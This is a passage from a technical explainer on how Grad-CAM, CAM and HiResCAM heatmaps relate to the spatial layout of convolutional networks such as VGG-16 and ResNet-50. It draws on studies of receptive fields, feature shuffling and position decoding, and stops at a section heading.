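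For $n$ layers with stride 1 and equal weights in every filter, the standard deviation of this curve is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n\,(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

The full receptive field grows in proportion to $n$, but the central region grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. With twenty layers of 3×3 filters, the full width is 41 pixels and $\sigma$ is 3.7, so most of the influence comes from the middle 15 pixels or so. Luo and colleagues call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. (The term is not used consistently: *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) applies it to the entire region that can affect a value.)

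For VGG-16, the sum must include the strides. Each layer adds $j_{l-1}^2(k_l^2-1)/12$ to the variance, and the total for conv5_3 gives $\sigma\approx 26$ pixels. On this estimate, most of the influence on a cell comes from a region about 106 pixels wide, centred on its patch, but only about a twentieth comes from the patch's own 16×16 pixels. The estimate assumes equal weights everywhere and treats max-pooling as averaging, so it indicates only the scale.

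Trained networks have less regular weights. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label street scenes pixel by pixel. Its four subsampling steps gave it a stride of 16 pixels, the same as conv5_3, and its full receptive field was 505 pixels wide. The effective receptive field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 pixels, or roughly nine cells, afterwards. In another ResNet, trained on 32×32 images, the effective receptive field also grew during training but never filled the image, even though the full one was 74 pixels wide.

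These results partly justify enlarging the small grid to image size. The centre of a cell's patch is a sensible guess at where its evidence lies, but the guess can be off by several cells. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) reports that in ResNet-50, measured on everyday photographs from the COCO collection, the effective receptive field roughly doubles from one stage to the next. The cells grow by the same factor, so the margin of error stays about the same in cells but roughly doubles in pixels at each stage.

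### When the influence is off-centre

The bell curve describes an average, and a particular cell may depart from it for a particular photograph. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, examined individual cells in the 7×7 grids of trained networks. They used gradients to alter an image's pixels in up to 500 small steps, pushing all the channels at one cell towards zero. They took the pixels that changed most to be the ones that mattered for that cell.

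Zhang and Günther found that when a 101-layer ResNet processed a photograph of a bear, some cells in the feature map depended on a small area such as the head or an ear, and others on much of the body and the background. The effect was stronger in the face recognition networks they examined. In the 34-layer version, each cell depended mostly on the part of the face underneath it, but in the 50- and 101-layer versions, cells in the top row depended on the centre of the face. They conclude that simply stretching a feature map over the image is unreliable for deep networks.

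The evidence is only a few pictures, so it can't show how common such shifts are. The face networks may also be a special case, because their input faces are all aligned the same way and the next layer has separate weights for each grid position. Training therefore doesn't require a cell to depend on the pixels underneath it. Also, the pixels that most easily suppress a value are not necessarily the ones that produced it.

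Zhang and Günther also compared heatmaps on 5,000 ImageNet photographs by removing the pixels each method ranked highest and scoring how fast the network's performance fell. With a tenth of the pixels removed, their own pixel-level method scored 0.43 and Grad-CAM scored 0.27. With half removed, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, at 2.26 against 2.17. These results are consistent with Grad-CAM finding the right part of the photograph but not the right pixels within it. However, the two methods differ in more than resolution, so the test does not isolate the effect of stretching the grid.

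The same difficulty arises in prototypical-part networks, which classify an image by comparing cells of the grid with learned examples of object parts. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) proposes marking each cell's actual receptive field on the image instead of stretching the grid, and limiting receptive fields to about the size of an object part. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) proposes passing each image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and training it to respond similarly both times. Both methods require changing the network, so neither helps explain an existing classifier.

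### What upsampling adds

To lay a 14×14 or 7×7 heatmap over a photograph, software must first enlarge it, a step called upsampling. The simplest way is to give every pixel the value of its nearest cell, which produces visible squares. Most Grad-CAM software uses bilinear interpolation instead, according to *Winsor-CAM* (2025). If a pixel lies a fraction $a$ of the way down and $b$ of the way across between the centres of four neighbouring cells, its value is

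$$(1-a)(1-b)H_{i,j}+a(1-b)H_{i+1,j}+(1-a)b\,H_{i,j+1}+ab\,H_{i+1,j+1}$$

where $H$ is the small heatmap. This adds smooth transitions and nothing else. All 50,176 pixels of the enlarged heatmap follow from 49 numbers in the case of ResNet-50, or 196 for VGG-16. A weighted average can't exceed the largest of its parts, so the brightest spot always falls at a cell centre or right beside it. And if two photographs produce the same small grid, their enlarged heatmaps are identical, even if the object is a thin diagonal branch in one and a round nest in the other.

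The smooth heatmap can look more precise than it is, because the interpolation formula creates what looks like a gradual decline in importance from the centre of an object outwards. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dermatologist who has to judge whether the border of a mole is irregular. A heatmap that marks only the general area of the mole does not help with this.

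Bilinear interpolation doesn't always hide the grid. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) found square blocks, with edges on the cell boundaries, in the Grad-CAM maps of three newer networks that also end in a 7×7 grid. Grad-CAM still did well with these networks in the pointing game, which counts a hit when the brightest point of the map lies on the object. According to the paper, one coarse blob over a large, central object is enough to score a hit, so a good score is weak evidence of finer alignment.

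Newer methods learn to upsample. *JAFAR* (2025) enlarges the feature maps from 14×14 to 224×224 before computing Grad-CAM, and its example heatmaps are sharper than those of rival methods. The added detail must come from the photograph or from what the upsampler has learned from other images, because the 14×14 grid doesn't contain it. A heatmap that follows the edge of a dog may improve localisation, but it is not evidence that the classifier used that edge.

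### Whether the classifier needs the layout

Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, tested whether the classifier uses the spatial arrangement of features, which is a separate question from how well the last convolutional layer's grid matches the photograph. They randomly shuffled the positions in each feature map separately before each of the last few convolutions, so that values from the same place in the image ended up in different places. For comparison, they shuffled the order of the channels and left the positions alone.

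Their main experiments used CIFAR-100, a collection of 32×32-pixel images in 100 classes. The table gives the accuracy of VGG-16, in per cent, with shuffling in its last four convolutional layers:

| Shuffling during training | Shuffling during testing | Positions shuffled | Channels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 74.10 | 74.10 |
| yes | yes | 74.07 | 67.56 |
| yes | no | 73.74 | 67.80 |
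| no | yes | 23.49 | 1.04 |

A network trained with shuffled positions loses almost no accuracy when seven of its thirteen layers are shuffled, reaching 71.44%. With ten layers shuffled, accuracy was 57.05%, compared with 4.84% for shuffled channels. Fan and colleagues got similar results by averaging the feature maps partway through the network and making all later layers fully connected.

In the last row of the table, an ordinary VGG-16, trained without shuffling, drops from 74.10% to 23.49% when its feature maps are shuffled at test time. Its late layers evidently depend on the spatial layout, although a network can learn to work without it. The drop doesn't measure the use of layout alone, because shuffling each feature map independently also separates features from the same spot, such as the colour and texture of one patch of fur.

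The result is also less impressive because the images are small. With VGG-16's usual pooling, a 32×32 image leaves a grid of 4×4 positions in the fourth group and 2×2 in the fifth, so there is little layout to destroy. On full-size ImageNet photographs, Fan and colleagues report results for far fewer layers. Shuffling only the input of the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 gave an accuracy of 73.51%, against 72.96% for the normal network. Shuffling the last block of ResNet-50 gave 74.68%, against 75.47% normally. These figures support a claim only about the last layer or block, which is where heatmap methods read the network, and not about the last third of the network.

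Fan and colleagues found that shuffling makes a network worse at locating objects. They trained a network to draw boxes around objects, with and without shuffling in the last layer before the part that predicts the boxes. Shuffling lowered average precision from 50% to 34%. The share of predictions with the right class hardly changed (73.3% without shuffling, 73.7% with it), but the share with the right class and a badly placed box doubled from 14.2% to 28.4%. Most of the additional errors involved small objects.

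A classifier can therefore be accurate without its heatmaps pointing to the right place. In the VGG-16 with shuffled inputs to conv5_3, positions in that layer's output don't match positions in the photograph, so a heatmap computed from them would be meaningless. Yet the network classifies ImageNet slightly better than the normal one. ResNet-50 has a milder version of the problem without any shuffling. It averages each final feature map, so rearranging the map's 49 cells doesn't change the class score, and training does not directly penalise the network for putting evidence in the wrong cell. If the evidence is usually near the right cell, that is because small filters take most of their information from nearby positions, and this tendency weakens as layers are added.

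A heatmap can be useful even when the classifier ignores the layout. Brendel and Bethge's BagNet ignores how its small patches are arranged, but each value in its last grid depends on a patch of at most 33×33 pixels, so the evidence for a high value must lie within that patch. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the corresponding region can cover the entire photograph.

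## Whether fully connected layers discard the layout

Step 3 of the argument, that fully connected layers lose the spatial layout, could mean that their output has no grid or that it no longer contains any information about where things were in the photograph. The way these layers work implies only that their output has no grid. Several experiments have recovered positions from fully connected layers, though less precisely than from convolutional ones.

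### Why the output has no grid

A fully connected layer takes a list of values $x$ and computes $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$, where each row of $W$ holds one unit's weights. The next layer computes $Vh+c$. Now put the units in a different order and move their weights along with them. If $P$ is the matrix that does the reordering and $P^{T}$ the one that undoes it, then

$$VP^{T}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(PWx+Pb)+c=V\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)+c$$

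because ReLU handles each value separately. The reordered network gives the same class scores for every image. Unit 17 is therefore no closer to unit 18 than to unit 3,000, and no arrangement of the 4,096 values in VGG-16's first fully connected layer is the right one to lay over a photograph.

The channels of a convolutional layer can be reordered in the same way, but its positions can't. A 3×3 filter uses the same weights at every position, so in general no such filter could produce the same grid with two cells swapped.

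A single fully connected unit doesn't correspond to a particular place in the image either. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Long, Shelhamer and Darrell, 2014) gives the receptive field of VGG-16's fully connected units as 404 pixels, wider than the whole image.

### How position can survive in a list

The first fully connected layer can distinguish positions because it has a separate weight for each combination of unit, channel and position, 102,760,448 in all (7×7×512×4,096). For example, if one channel responds to dogs' ears, a unit can give that channel large weights on the left of the grid and small ones on the right.

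A few such units would be enough to record a position. Suppose that the values $x(i,j)$ of one channel are above zero only at a dog's ears, and that two units compute

$$s=\sum_{i,j}x(i,j),\qquad t=\sum_{i,j}j\,x(i,j)$$

Then $t/s$ gives the average column of the ears to within a fraction of a cell. A third unit with row numbers as its weights would give their height in the same way.

Only experiments can show whether training produces anything like this. The layer turns 25,088 values into 4,096, so its input can change in at least 20,992 independent directions without affecting its output. Training determines which directions those are. Classification gives little reason to preserve the layout, since the shuffling experiments of Fan and colleagues showed that a network can learn to classify without it in its late layers. But training doesn't penalise any position information that remains,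 as long as the classes are still easy to separate.

### Predicting positions with a linear formula

Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *Persistent Evidence of Local Image Properties in Generic ConvNets*, tested whether positions could be predicted from the first fully connected layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They predicted each coordinate as $y\approx w^{T}f+w_0$, where $f$ is the layer's list of 4,096 values. They fitted the weights $w$ on annotated photographs by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. A good prediction means that the layer holds positions in a form that a linear formula can easily use, unlike the raw pixels, which also contain all the positions.

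In photographs of faces, regression from the fully connected layer located points on the eyes, mouth and chin clearly better than the same regression from raw pixels. Objects were harder. Across 20 kinds of object, 27.8% of the predicted points were off by no more than a tenth of the longer side of the object's box. An earlier method that searched AlexNet's last convolutional layer with a sliding window got 33.3%, although the fully connected layer did better for dogs and chairs.

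Some of the 27.8% doesn't depend on the layer, because each kind of object had its own formulas, and the constant $w_0$ can express the usual place of a point without using $f$. A method that combined hand-designed features with knowledge of the usual places did slightly better than the fully connected layer.

Razavian and colleagues also fitted 18,900 formulas to predict, from the layer's output, which of 20 classes, or background, covered each cell of a 30×30 grid. The average precision was 20.7%, compared with 47.5% for the best segmentation method at the time. The layer evidently keeps a rough layout but loses much of the detail.

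### Two ways of rebuilding the photograph

Attempts to reconstruct whole photographs seem to contradict each other. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, searched for an image that gives nearly the same values in a chosen layer as the original photograph does. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step to minimise, apart from some scaling constants,

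$$\frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x_0)\|^2}{\|\Phi(x_0)\|^2}+\lambda R(x)$$

where $x_0$ is the photograph, $x$ the reconstruction, $\Phi$ the network up to the chosen layer, and $R$ a penalty on extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

The search produced faithful copies of the photograph from AlexNet's convolutional layers, though they got fuzzier with depth. The fully connected layers yielded a jumble of parts similar to those in the photograph. One flamingo became several flamingos or pieces of them, in different places and sizes. The researchers used the same penalty weight $\lambda$ from the last convolutional layer onwards, so a change in the penalty doesn't explain the difference.

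Mahendran and Vedaldi's longer study, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2016), found similar results for the second fully connected layer of VGG-16. A monkey's eye was also about 20% larger in the reconstruction than in the original. They concluded that a photograph and a scrambled version of its parts are equivalent in the deepest layers.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, got a different result from nearly the same AlexNet. They trained a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the values that one of AlexNet's layers computed for them, minimising the squared difference in pixels. Even from the last layer's 1,000 class scores, the decoder produced a blurred image with the right colours and with large objects in roughly the right places.

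There was still a clear loss at the first fully connected layer, where the error was about twice as high as at the last convolutional layer. The smaller number of values explains only part of this. When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained AlexNet and the decoder together only to reproduce the photograph, the error from the fully connected layers was much lower. Training for classification therefore removes information that the 4,096 values could have held.

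Mixing the values of two photographs revealed the loss of the grid. Mixed values from the last convolutional layer gave one picture laid over the other, as expected if each position kept its own content. Mixed values from the first fully connected layer gave a picture partway between the two, and changing the proportions morphed one photograph smoothly into the other.

The results from the two methods are compatible, because a decoder that minimises squared error approximates an average:

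$$\hat f(\phi)=\mathbb{E}[\,x\mid\phi\,]$$

This is the mean of all natural photographs that could have produced the values $\phi$, weighted by their probability. If the values leave it equally likely that a dog was on the left or on the right, the mean has a faint dog on each side. If they make the left more likely, the dog on the left is clearer. A single blurred dog in the correct place is therefore evidence that the values contain position information. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search doesn't weight photographs by probability in this way. It returns one image whose values are close to the original's, and that image could have two dogs.

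The search also matches the values only approximately. In AlexNet's fully connected layers, the remaining mismatch was between 8.5% and 18.7% of the typical distance between two photographs. If position affects only a small part of the values, the search can get position wrong and still match them closely, while a decoder trained on many photographs can still recover it. This explanation is consistent with one result from Dosovitskiy and Brox, whose reconstructions from the last layer depended more on the many small class scores than on the five largest.

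Part of the decoder's success comes from what it has learned about photographs in general. Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained decoders on older, hand-designed features computed from greyscale versions of the photographs. These decoders often gave sky, sea, grass and trees their correct colours, although the features contained no colour. When they gave the AlexNet decoders random values, the decoders for fully connected layers produced fairly realistic images, while the one for the last convolutional layer produced something like abstract art. A decoder that has learned this much about photographs could put the sky at the top and a dog in the middle because that is where they usually are.

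Dosovitskiy and Brox ran a controlled test for colour. They changed a red apple in a photograph to green and to blue, and the decoder recovered the colour from the class scores. The equivalent test for position would be to move one object around on an unchanging background.

### Position after global average pooling

Islam and colleagues ran a test of this kind on networks that end in global average pooling, as ResNet-50 does. Averaging looks like a surer way to destroy position information than a fully connected layer, since it gives every position the same weight. They placed a small picture from the CIFAR-10 collection in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained an 18-layer ResNet to identify the cell. In one version, the averages of the last feature maps served directly as the scores for the cells. In the other, the network shuffled the list of averages at random before a final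 fully connected layer. They also trained both versions to identify the object, which belonged to one of ten classes. The table gives the accuracies with zero padding, in per cent:

| Grid | Cell, by guessing | Cell, channels in order | Cell, channels shuffled | Object, channels in order | Object, channels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 11.1 | 100 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 73.6 |
| 5×5 | 4.0 | 100 | 37.8 | 82.4 | 72.2 |
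| 7×7 | 2.0 | 100 | 21.4 | 82.1 | 69.9 |

Averages over the whole grid can therefore identify a position without error. This is possible because feature maps are not perfectly equivariant. If they were, moving the picture by a whole number of strides would move the values around the grid without changing their average. In a real network, the response to the picture changes with its distance from the border, and training can turn these differences into a channel that is high only when the picture is in, say, the top left cell. Two other kinds of padding, which copy or mirror the image's edge to fill the border, also gave 100% accuracy.

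Islam and colleagues conclude that position information depends on the order of the channels, while information about the object mostly doesn't. "Order" here means only that each channel keeps its own weights in the next layer, so a fixed reordering of the channels would make no difference if the weights were reordered to match.

The contrast between position and object is also weaker than it looks. On the 3×3 grid, the shuffled network identified the correct cell out of nine more accurately than the correct object out of ten. Larger grids had more cells but still only ten kinds of object. The networks also made 20 passes through the training images for the location task and 100 for the object task.

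A bigger limitation is that Islam and colleagues trained these networks to report location, which an ordinary classifier has no need to do. In a supplementary experiment, they took an 18-layer ResNet already trained on ImageNet, froze its weights, and trained only a small readout on its last feature maps. If $z(i,j)$ is the list of channel values at one of $N$ positions, the readout applies the same weights $W$ at every position and then averages. This is equivalent to a linear formula on the pooled list:

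$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}W z(i,j)=W\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}z(i,j)\right)$$

They report that the readout could recover the location, and that it failed when they shuffled the channels. So an ordinary classifier's pooled features contain some position information. But a single picture on a black background is an easy case, and the result doesn't show how much position information the features keep for a cluttered photograph.

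Networks whose task requires positions also rely on such channels. Islam and colleagues studied a network based on ResNet-50 that labels each pixel in street scenes. They ranked its 2,048 channels by how much each channel's average changed when they mirrored the image. Setting the top 500 channels to zero lowered the network's score, the mean intersection over union, from 74.0% to 64.7%, while setting 500 random channels to zero lowered it only to 70.5%.

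### Sliding a fully connected layer over a larger image

A fully connected layer can get a grid back if the input image is larger. The units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer then act as 7×7 filters that slide over the last grid instead of fitting in only one place. The units of the other two layers become 1×1 filters, which combine the channels at one position. As Long and colleagues explain, the converted network accepts images of any size and produces a map of scores for each class. If the image is $n$ pixels wide and $n$ is a multiple of 32, the number of places along each side is

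$$\frac{n}{32}-7+1=\frac{n-224}{32}+1$$

A 384×384-pixel image gives a 12×12 grid after the last pooling layer, and so a 6×6 grid of scores for each class.

Each of these 36 cells holds roughly the scores that the original network would give to a 224-pixel crop from that part of the image. Simonyan and Zisserman point out that the scores aren't exactly the same, because a separate crop is padded with zeros where the larger image has real neighbouring content. Running the network once over the larger image is also much faster than scoring each crop separately. Long and colleagues computed a 10×10 grid of AlexNet scores for a 500-pixel image in 22 milliseconds, while a single crop took 1.2 milliseconds, so a hundred crops would take about 120 milliseconds.

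*Transfer Learning from Deep Features for Remote Sensing and Poverty Mapping* (2015) uses the same conversion to predict the brightness of lights at night. A 400×400-pixel image gives a 2×2 grid with 4,096 features in each cell, and each cell covers one of four overlapping quadrants of the image. The network then averages the features across the four cells, which removes the grid.

A grid of class scores is a kind of heatmap, but it shows something different from Grad-CAM. Each cell gives a single score for a window 224 pixels wide, with no breakdown by location inside the window. Neighbouring windows share 192 of their 224 columns. To get as many cells as conv5_3 has, the image would have to be 640 pixels wide, and each window would then cover only about a third of the image's width. The score for a window containing a dog's shoulder may have little to do with why the network recognised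 the whole dog in the 224-pixel version.

The converted layers can locate objects after further training. Long and colleagues replaced VGG-16's final layer, trained the network on images labelled pixel by pixel, and reached a mean intersection over union of 56.0% on the PASCAL VOC dataset. They still found the output too coarse, because its stride was 32 pixels.

### How much of step 3 the argument needs

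A fully connected layer has only one position when the input is the usual size, so Grad-CAM would give a single number for the whole photograph, even if the layer's values reveal where the dog was. Selvaraju and colleagues state that fully connected layers lose spatial information. That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, but their argument depends only on the loss of the grid.

Decoding positions from the layer can show where an object probably was, but not which regions the class score depended on. Birchfield's network relied on a white square in the corner to recognise cars. A decoder might have located the car correctly without showing that the score depended on the square.

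The position-specific weights of the first fully connected layer can still affect a heatmap. They help determine how strongly the class score responds to each cell of the last convolutional layer, so they affect the gradients that Grad-CAM computes for those cells and then averages over the grid.

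## How Grad-CAM reads the last layer, and where it loses position

Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight and adds up the weighted maps. In a network that ends with global average pooling and one linear layer, such as ResNet-50, the result shows exactly how much each cell of the last grid contributed to the class score. In a network like VGG-16, whose classifier has separate weights for each position, Grad-CAM can mark cells that contributed nothing.

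### Class activation mapping

CAM, the older method, comes from rearranging the formula for the class score. In ResNet-50, where each feature map $A_k$ has $Z=49$ positions and a weight $w_{c,k}$ for the class, the order of addition doesn't matter, so the sum over channels can come first:

$$S_c=b_c+\sum_k w_{c,k}\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A_k(i,j)=b_c+\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\underbrace{\sum_k w_{c,k}\,A_k(i,j)}_{M_c(i,j)}$$

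The inner sum $M_c$ has one value for each position, and this grid of values is the CAM heatmap. Apart from the constant $b_c$, the class score is the mean of the heatmap. (Zhou and colleagues add up each feature map instead of averaging it and set the constant to zero, so in their version the score is the sum of the heatmap.)

For example, suppose the last layer has two feature maps on a 2×2 grid, with weights 1 and −0.5 for the class:

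$$1\cdot\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}-0.5\cdot\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The mean of the heatmap is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. The network gets the same score by averaging first. Each feature map has a mean of 1, and 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The top left cell raised the score by 1 and the bottom right cell lowered it by 0.5.

Each class has its own weights, so the same feature maps give different heatmaps. In one photograph from Zhou and colleagues, the heatmap for "dome" is bright on the round upper part of a building, and the heatmap for "palace" is bright on the flat part below.

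CAM requires that only pooling and one linear layer follow the feature maps. To use it with VGG-16, Zhou and colleagues replaced everything after conv5_3 the same way they had replaced GoogLeNet's final stages. The network's first guess was then wrong for 33.4% of images, up from 31.2%. For AlexNet, this error rate rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, or to 44.9% in a version with two added convolutional layers.

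The type of pooling also affects the heatmap. When the shortened GoogLeNet used max-pooling over the whole grid instead of averaging, it classified almost as well (35.6% error against 35.0%), but its top-five localisation error rose from 43.0% to 45.3%. Zhou and colleagues explain that an average rises with every part of the object the network detects, whereas a maximum depends only on the strongest response. Training with average pooling therefore encourages the network to respond to more of the object.

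### Gradients instead of classifier weights

Grad-CAM avoids the retraining by calculating weights from gradients. It takes the derivative of the class score with respect to every value in the target layer, averages the derivatives over each feature map, and uses the averages as weights:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)},\qquad L_c(i,j)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k\,A_k(i,j)\Big)$$

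These derivatives exist no matter which layers follow the target layer, so the method works on an unmodified VGG-16. The method needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

If the network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the derivative is $w_{c,k}/Z$ at every position. Averaging 49 equal numbers changes nothing, so $\alpha_k=w_{c,k}/Z$ and the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU is the CAM map divided by $Z$. Selvaraju and colleagues write $\alpha_k=w_{c,k}$ in their main text and explain in an appendix that the constant disappears when software rescales the map for display. In the 2×2 example, the weights are 0.25 and −0.125, and the map before the ReLU is

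$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Its values are the two contributions to the score, and they add up to 0.5.

The ReLU then replaces −0.5 with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues justify this by saying that negative values probably belong to other classes in the photograph. In a test with one crop per image, the top-one localisation error of the boxes was 59.7% with the ReLU and 75.0% without it. But the heatmap's values now add up to 1 while the score is 0.5, so the heatmap no longer accounts for the score. To show the evidence against a class, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients and compute a second heatmap, which in the example would mark only the bottom right cell.

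Choosing a formula by the accuracy of its bounding boxes can be misleading. In another test, Selvaraju and colleagues took the absolute value of every derivative. This reduced the localisation error slightly, to 58.2%, even though the weights no longer distinguished evidence for a class from evidence against it. They point out that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so the test rarely penalises a heatmap for marking the wrong one.

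### A second reason for choosing the last layer

The usual argument for the last layer depends on what its channels represent. Swapping the order of the sums over channels and positions gives another reason, which holds whatever the channels represent. If only averaging over positions and one linear layer follow the target layer, the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU splits the class score, minus the linear layer's bias, exactly among the cells.

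Earlier layers generally have no such split. Further convolutions and ReLUs come between the feature maps and the score, so the effect of one cell depends on the values of others. Selvaraju and colleagues describe $\alpha_k$ as a partial linearisation of the rest of the network, meaning a straight-line approximation of a curved function. In ResNet-50, the path from the last grid to the score is already linear, so the approximation is exact.

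Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, gets to the same conclusion from game theory. He treats the cells of the grid as players who together earn the class score. A player's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the players could join, and Cai represents a cell that hasn't yet joined by setting all its channels to zero. If the score is linear in the cells' values, a cell adds the same amount whenever it joins, so its Shapley value is

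$$\phi(i,j)=\sum_k\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}\,A_k(i,j)$$

For other networks, this formula is only a first-order approximation. When the target layer comes just before global average pooling, the formula gives the same map as Grad-CAM before the ReLU, and Cai calls this case "optimal". He also proposes ShapleyCAM, which adds second derivatives to improve the approximation. The class score is linear in ResNet-50's last layer, so its second derivatives are zero and the addition makes no difference there unless the heatmap explains something else, such as a probability.

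An exact split of the class score can highlight regions that don't affect the class probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. If a patch of sky adds 3 to the score of every class, it will be bright in every class's heatmap, but the probabilities would be the same without it. A fair comparison of two classes would subtract one map from the other before applying the ReLU.

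Grad-CAM splits the score among grid cells rather than pixels, and each cell in ResNet-50's last layer can depend on every pixel. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports that for most classes of defect on semiconductor wafers, Grad-CAM maps from a DenseNet-121 had a blob in the lower left or lower right that didn't follow the shape of the defect. The maps contained almost no information about where the defects were. They still split the score correctly among the cells if they came from the network's last grid and the network ended in global average pooling and one linear layer, as DenseNets normally do.

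The paper attributes the blobs mostly to the filters the network learned rather than to the image. The blobs could also come from evidence ending up in the wrong cell, which Zhang and Günther observed happening in other deep networks.

### When each position has its own weights

The simplest classifier with position-specific weights, which VGG-16 also has, is a single fully connected layer on one 2×2 feature map. Let the feature map and the weights for the class be

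$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The score is 4, and all of it comes from the top left cell. The derivative of the score with respect to each cell is that cell's weight, so the average derivative is $\alpha=1/4$. Grad-CAM multiplies the entire feature map by this number:

$$\tfrac14\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

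The classifier gives the bottom right cell a weight of zero, but the cell is as bright as the top left one because averaging discards the position the weight belonged to.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose leaving out the average. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each value by its own derivative and then adds up the channels:

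$$H_c(i,j)=\sum_k\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}\,A_k(i,j)$$

This is also Cai's formula for the Shapley value. In the example it gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\odot\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell. The map marks only the cell that the classifier used, and its values add up to the score.

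Grad-CAM can also get the sign wrong. If the weights in the two corners are 3 and −1, the score is 12 − 4 = 8. The average derivative is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both corners a value of 2 and shows the bottom right cell as evidence for the class, although that cell lowered the score by 4. HiResCAM gives the corners 12 and −4. Draelos and Carin explain that Grad-CAM makes this error because a single weight can only scale or invert a feature map as a whole.

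They prove that HiResCAM marks exactly the cells that increase the class score, on two conditions. The target layer must be the last convolutional layer, and the network must end in one fully connected layer, with or without global average pooling before it. The derivatives are then the classifier's own weights (divided by $Z$ if there is pooling), and the products are the terms that the network adds up to get the score. Before the ReLU, the methods compare as follows:

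| After the last convolutional layer | Example | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, one fully connected layer | ResNet-50 | splits the score exactly | gives the same map |
| One fully connected layer, no averaging | the 2×2 example | can mark unused cells | splits the score exactly |
| Several fully connected layers | VGG-16 | can mark unused cells | has no guarantee |

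For many modern classifiers, replacing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM at the last layer does not change the heatmap. For VGG-16, it may help but has no guarantee. It turns an inexact map into an exact one only for networks with a single fully connected layer and no averaging, and Draelos and Carin had to modify a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to get examples.

In VGG-16, the layers after conv5_3 consist of max-pooling, ReLUs and weighted sums. For any one image, they act as a linear formula, which depends on which units are above zero and which values are the largest in their pooling blocks. The score is therefore the sum of the HiResCAM values plus a remainder from the layers' biases. But a change in one cell can switch units on or off, which changes the formula for all the other cells, and the cell's HiResCAM value doesn't include this effect.

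The final pooling layer also passes the gradient back to only one value in each 2×2 block, so normally at most 49 of the 196 values in a conv5_3 feature map have a nonzero gradient. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all 196 values, including the zeros, and multiplies each value by that average.

### How far the two maps differ in practice

Draelos and Carin trained their two modified networks to recognise the 20 kinds of object in the PASCAL VOC 2012 collection, then measured the distance between each heatmap and the locations the network had used. For Grad-CAM on the ResNet, the average distance across images ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. For HiResCAM it was always zero by construction, because the reference is the same quantity that HiResCAM computes. The measurements show only that Grad-CAM erred on every kind of object, and more on some than on others.

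Grad-CAM was nevertheless better than HiResCAM at outlining objects. When Draelos and Carin turned the heatmaps into outlines, using the best threshold for each method and kind of object, the mean intersection over union on the ResNet was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM. The difference was smaller on the DenseNet, where Grad-CAM scored 29.4% and HiResCAM 28.9%.

They also showed paid raters 250 pairs of heatmaps from the ResNet without saying which method had produced each one. For most kinds of object, the raters more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM's map as more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM's in 13%. For potted plants, however, they chose HiResCAM's highlight as larger in 68% of answers.

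Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM heatmaps match object outlines well because they spread beyond the regions the network used. A classifier can often recognise a dog from its head. If a channel responds to fur all over the dog but the classifier uses only the response at the head, Grad-CAM still applies one weight to the whole feature map, so it highlights the body too. The heatmap then fits the dog's outline better but shows less accurately what the classifier used. Draelos and Carin therefore reject overlap with an object as a test of faithfulness.

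The difference could matter in medicine. On two chest scans, HiResCAM located the evidence for a lung abnormality in the lungs, while Grad-CAM, applied to the same network and scans, placed it in the body wall and the heart. The networks in this comparison and the PASCAL one both had position-specific classifiers, so a ResNet-50 with its usual final layers would not show this error.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

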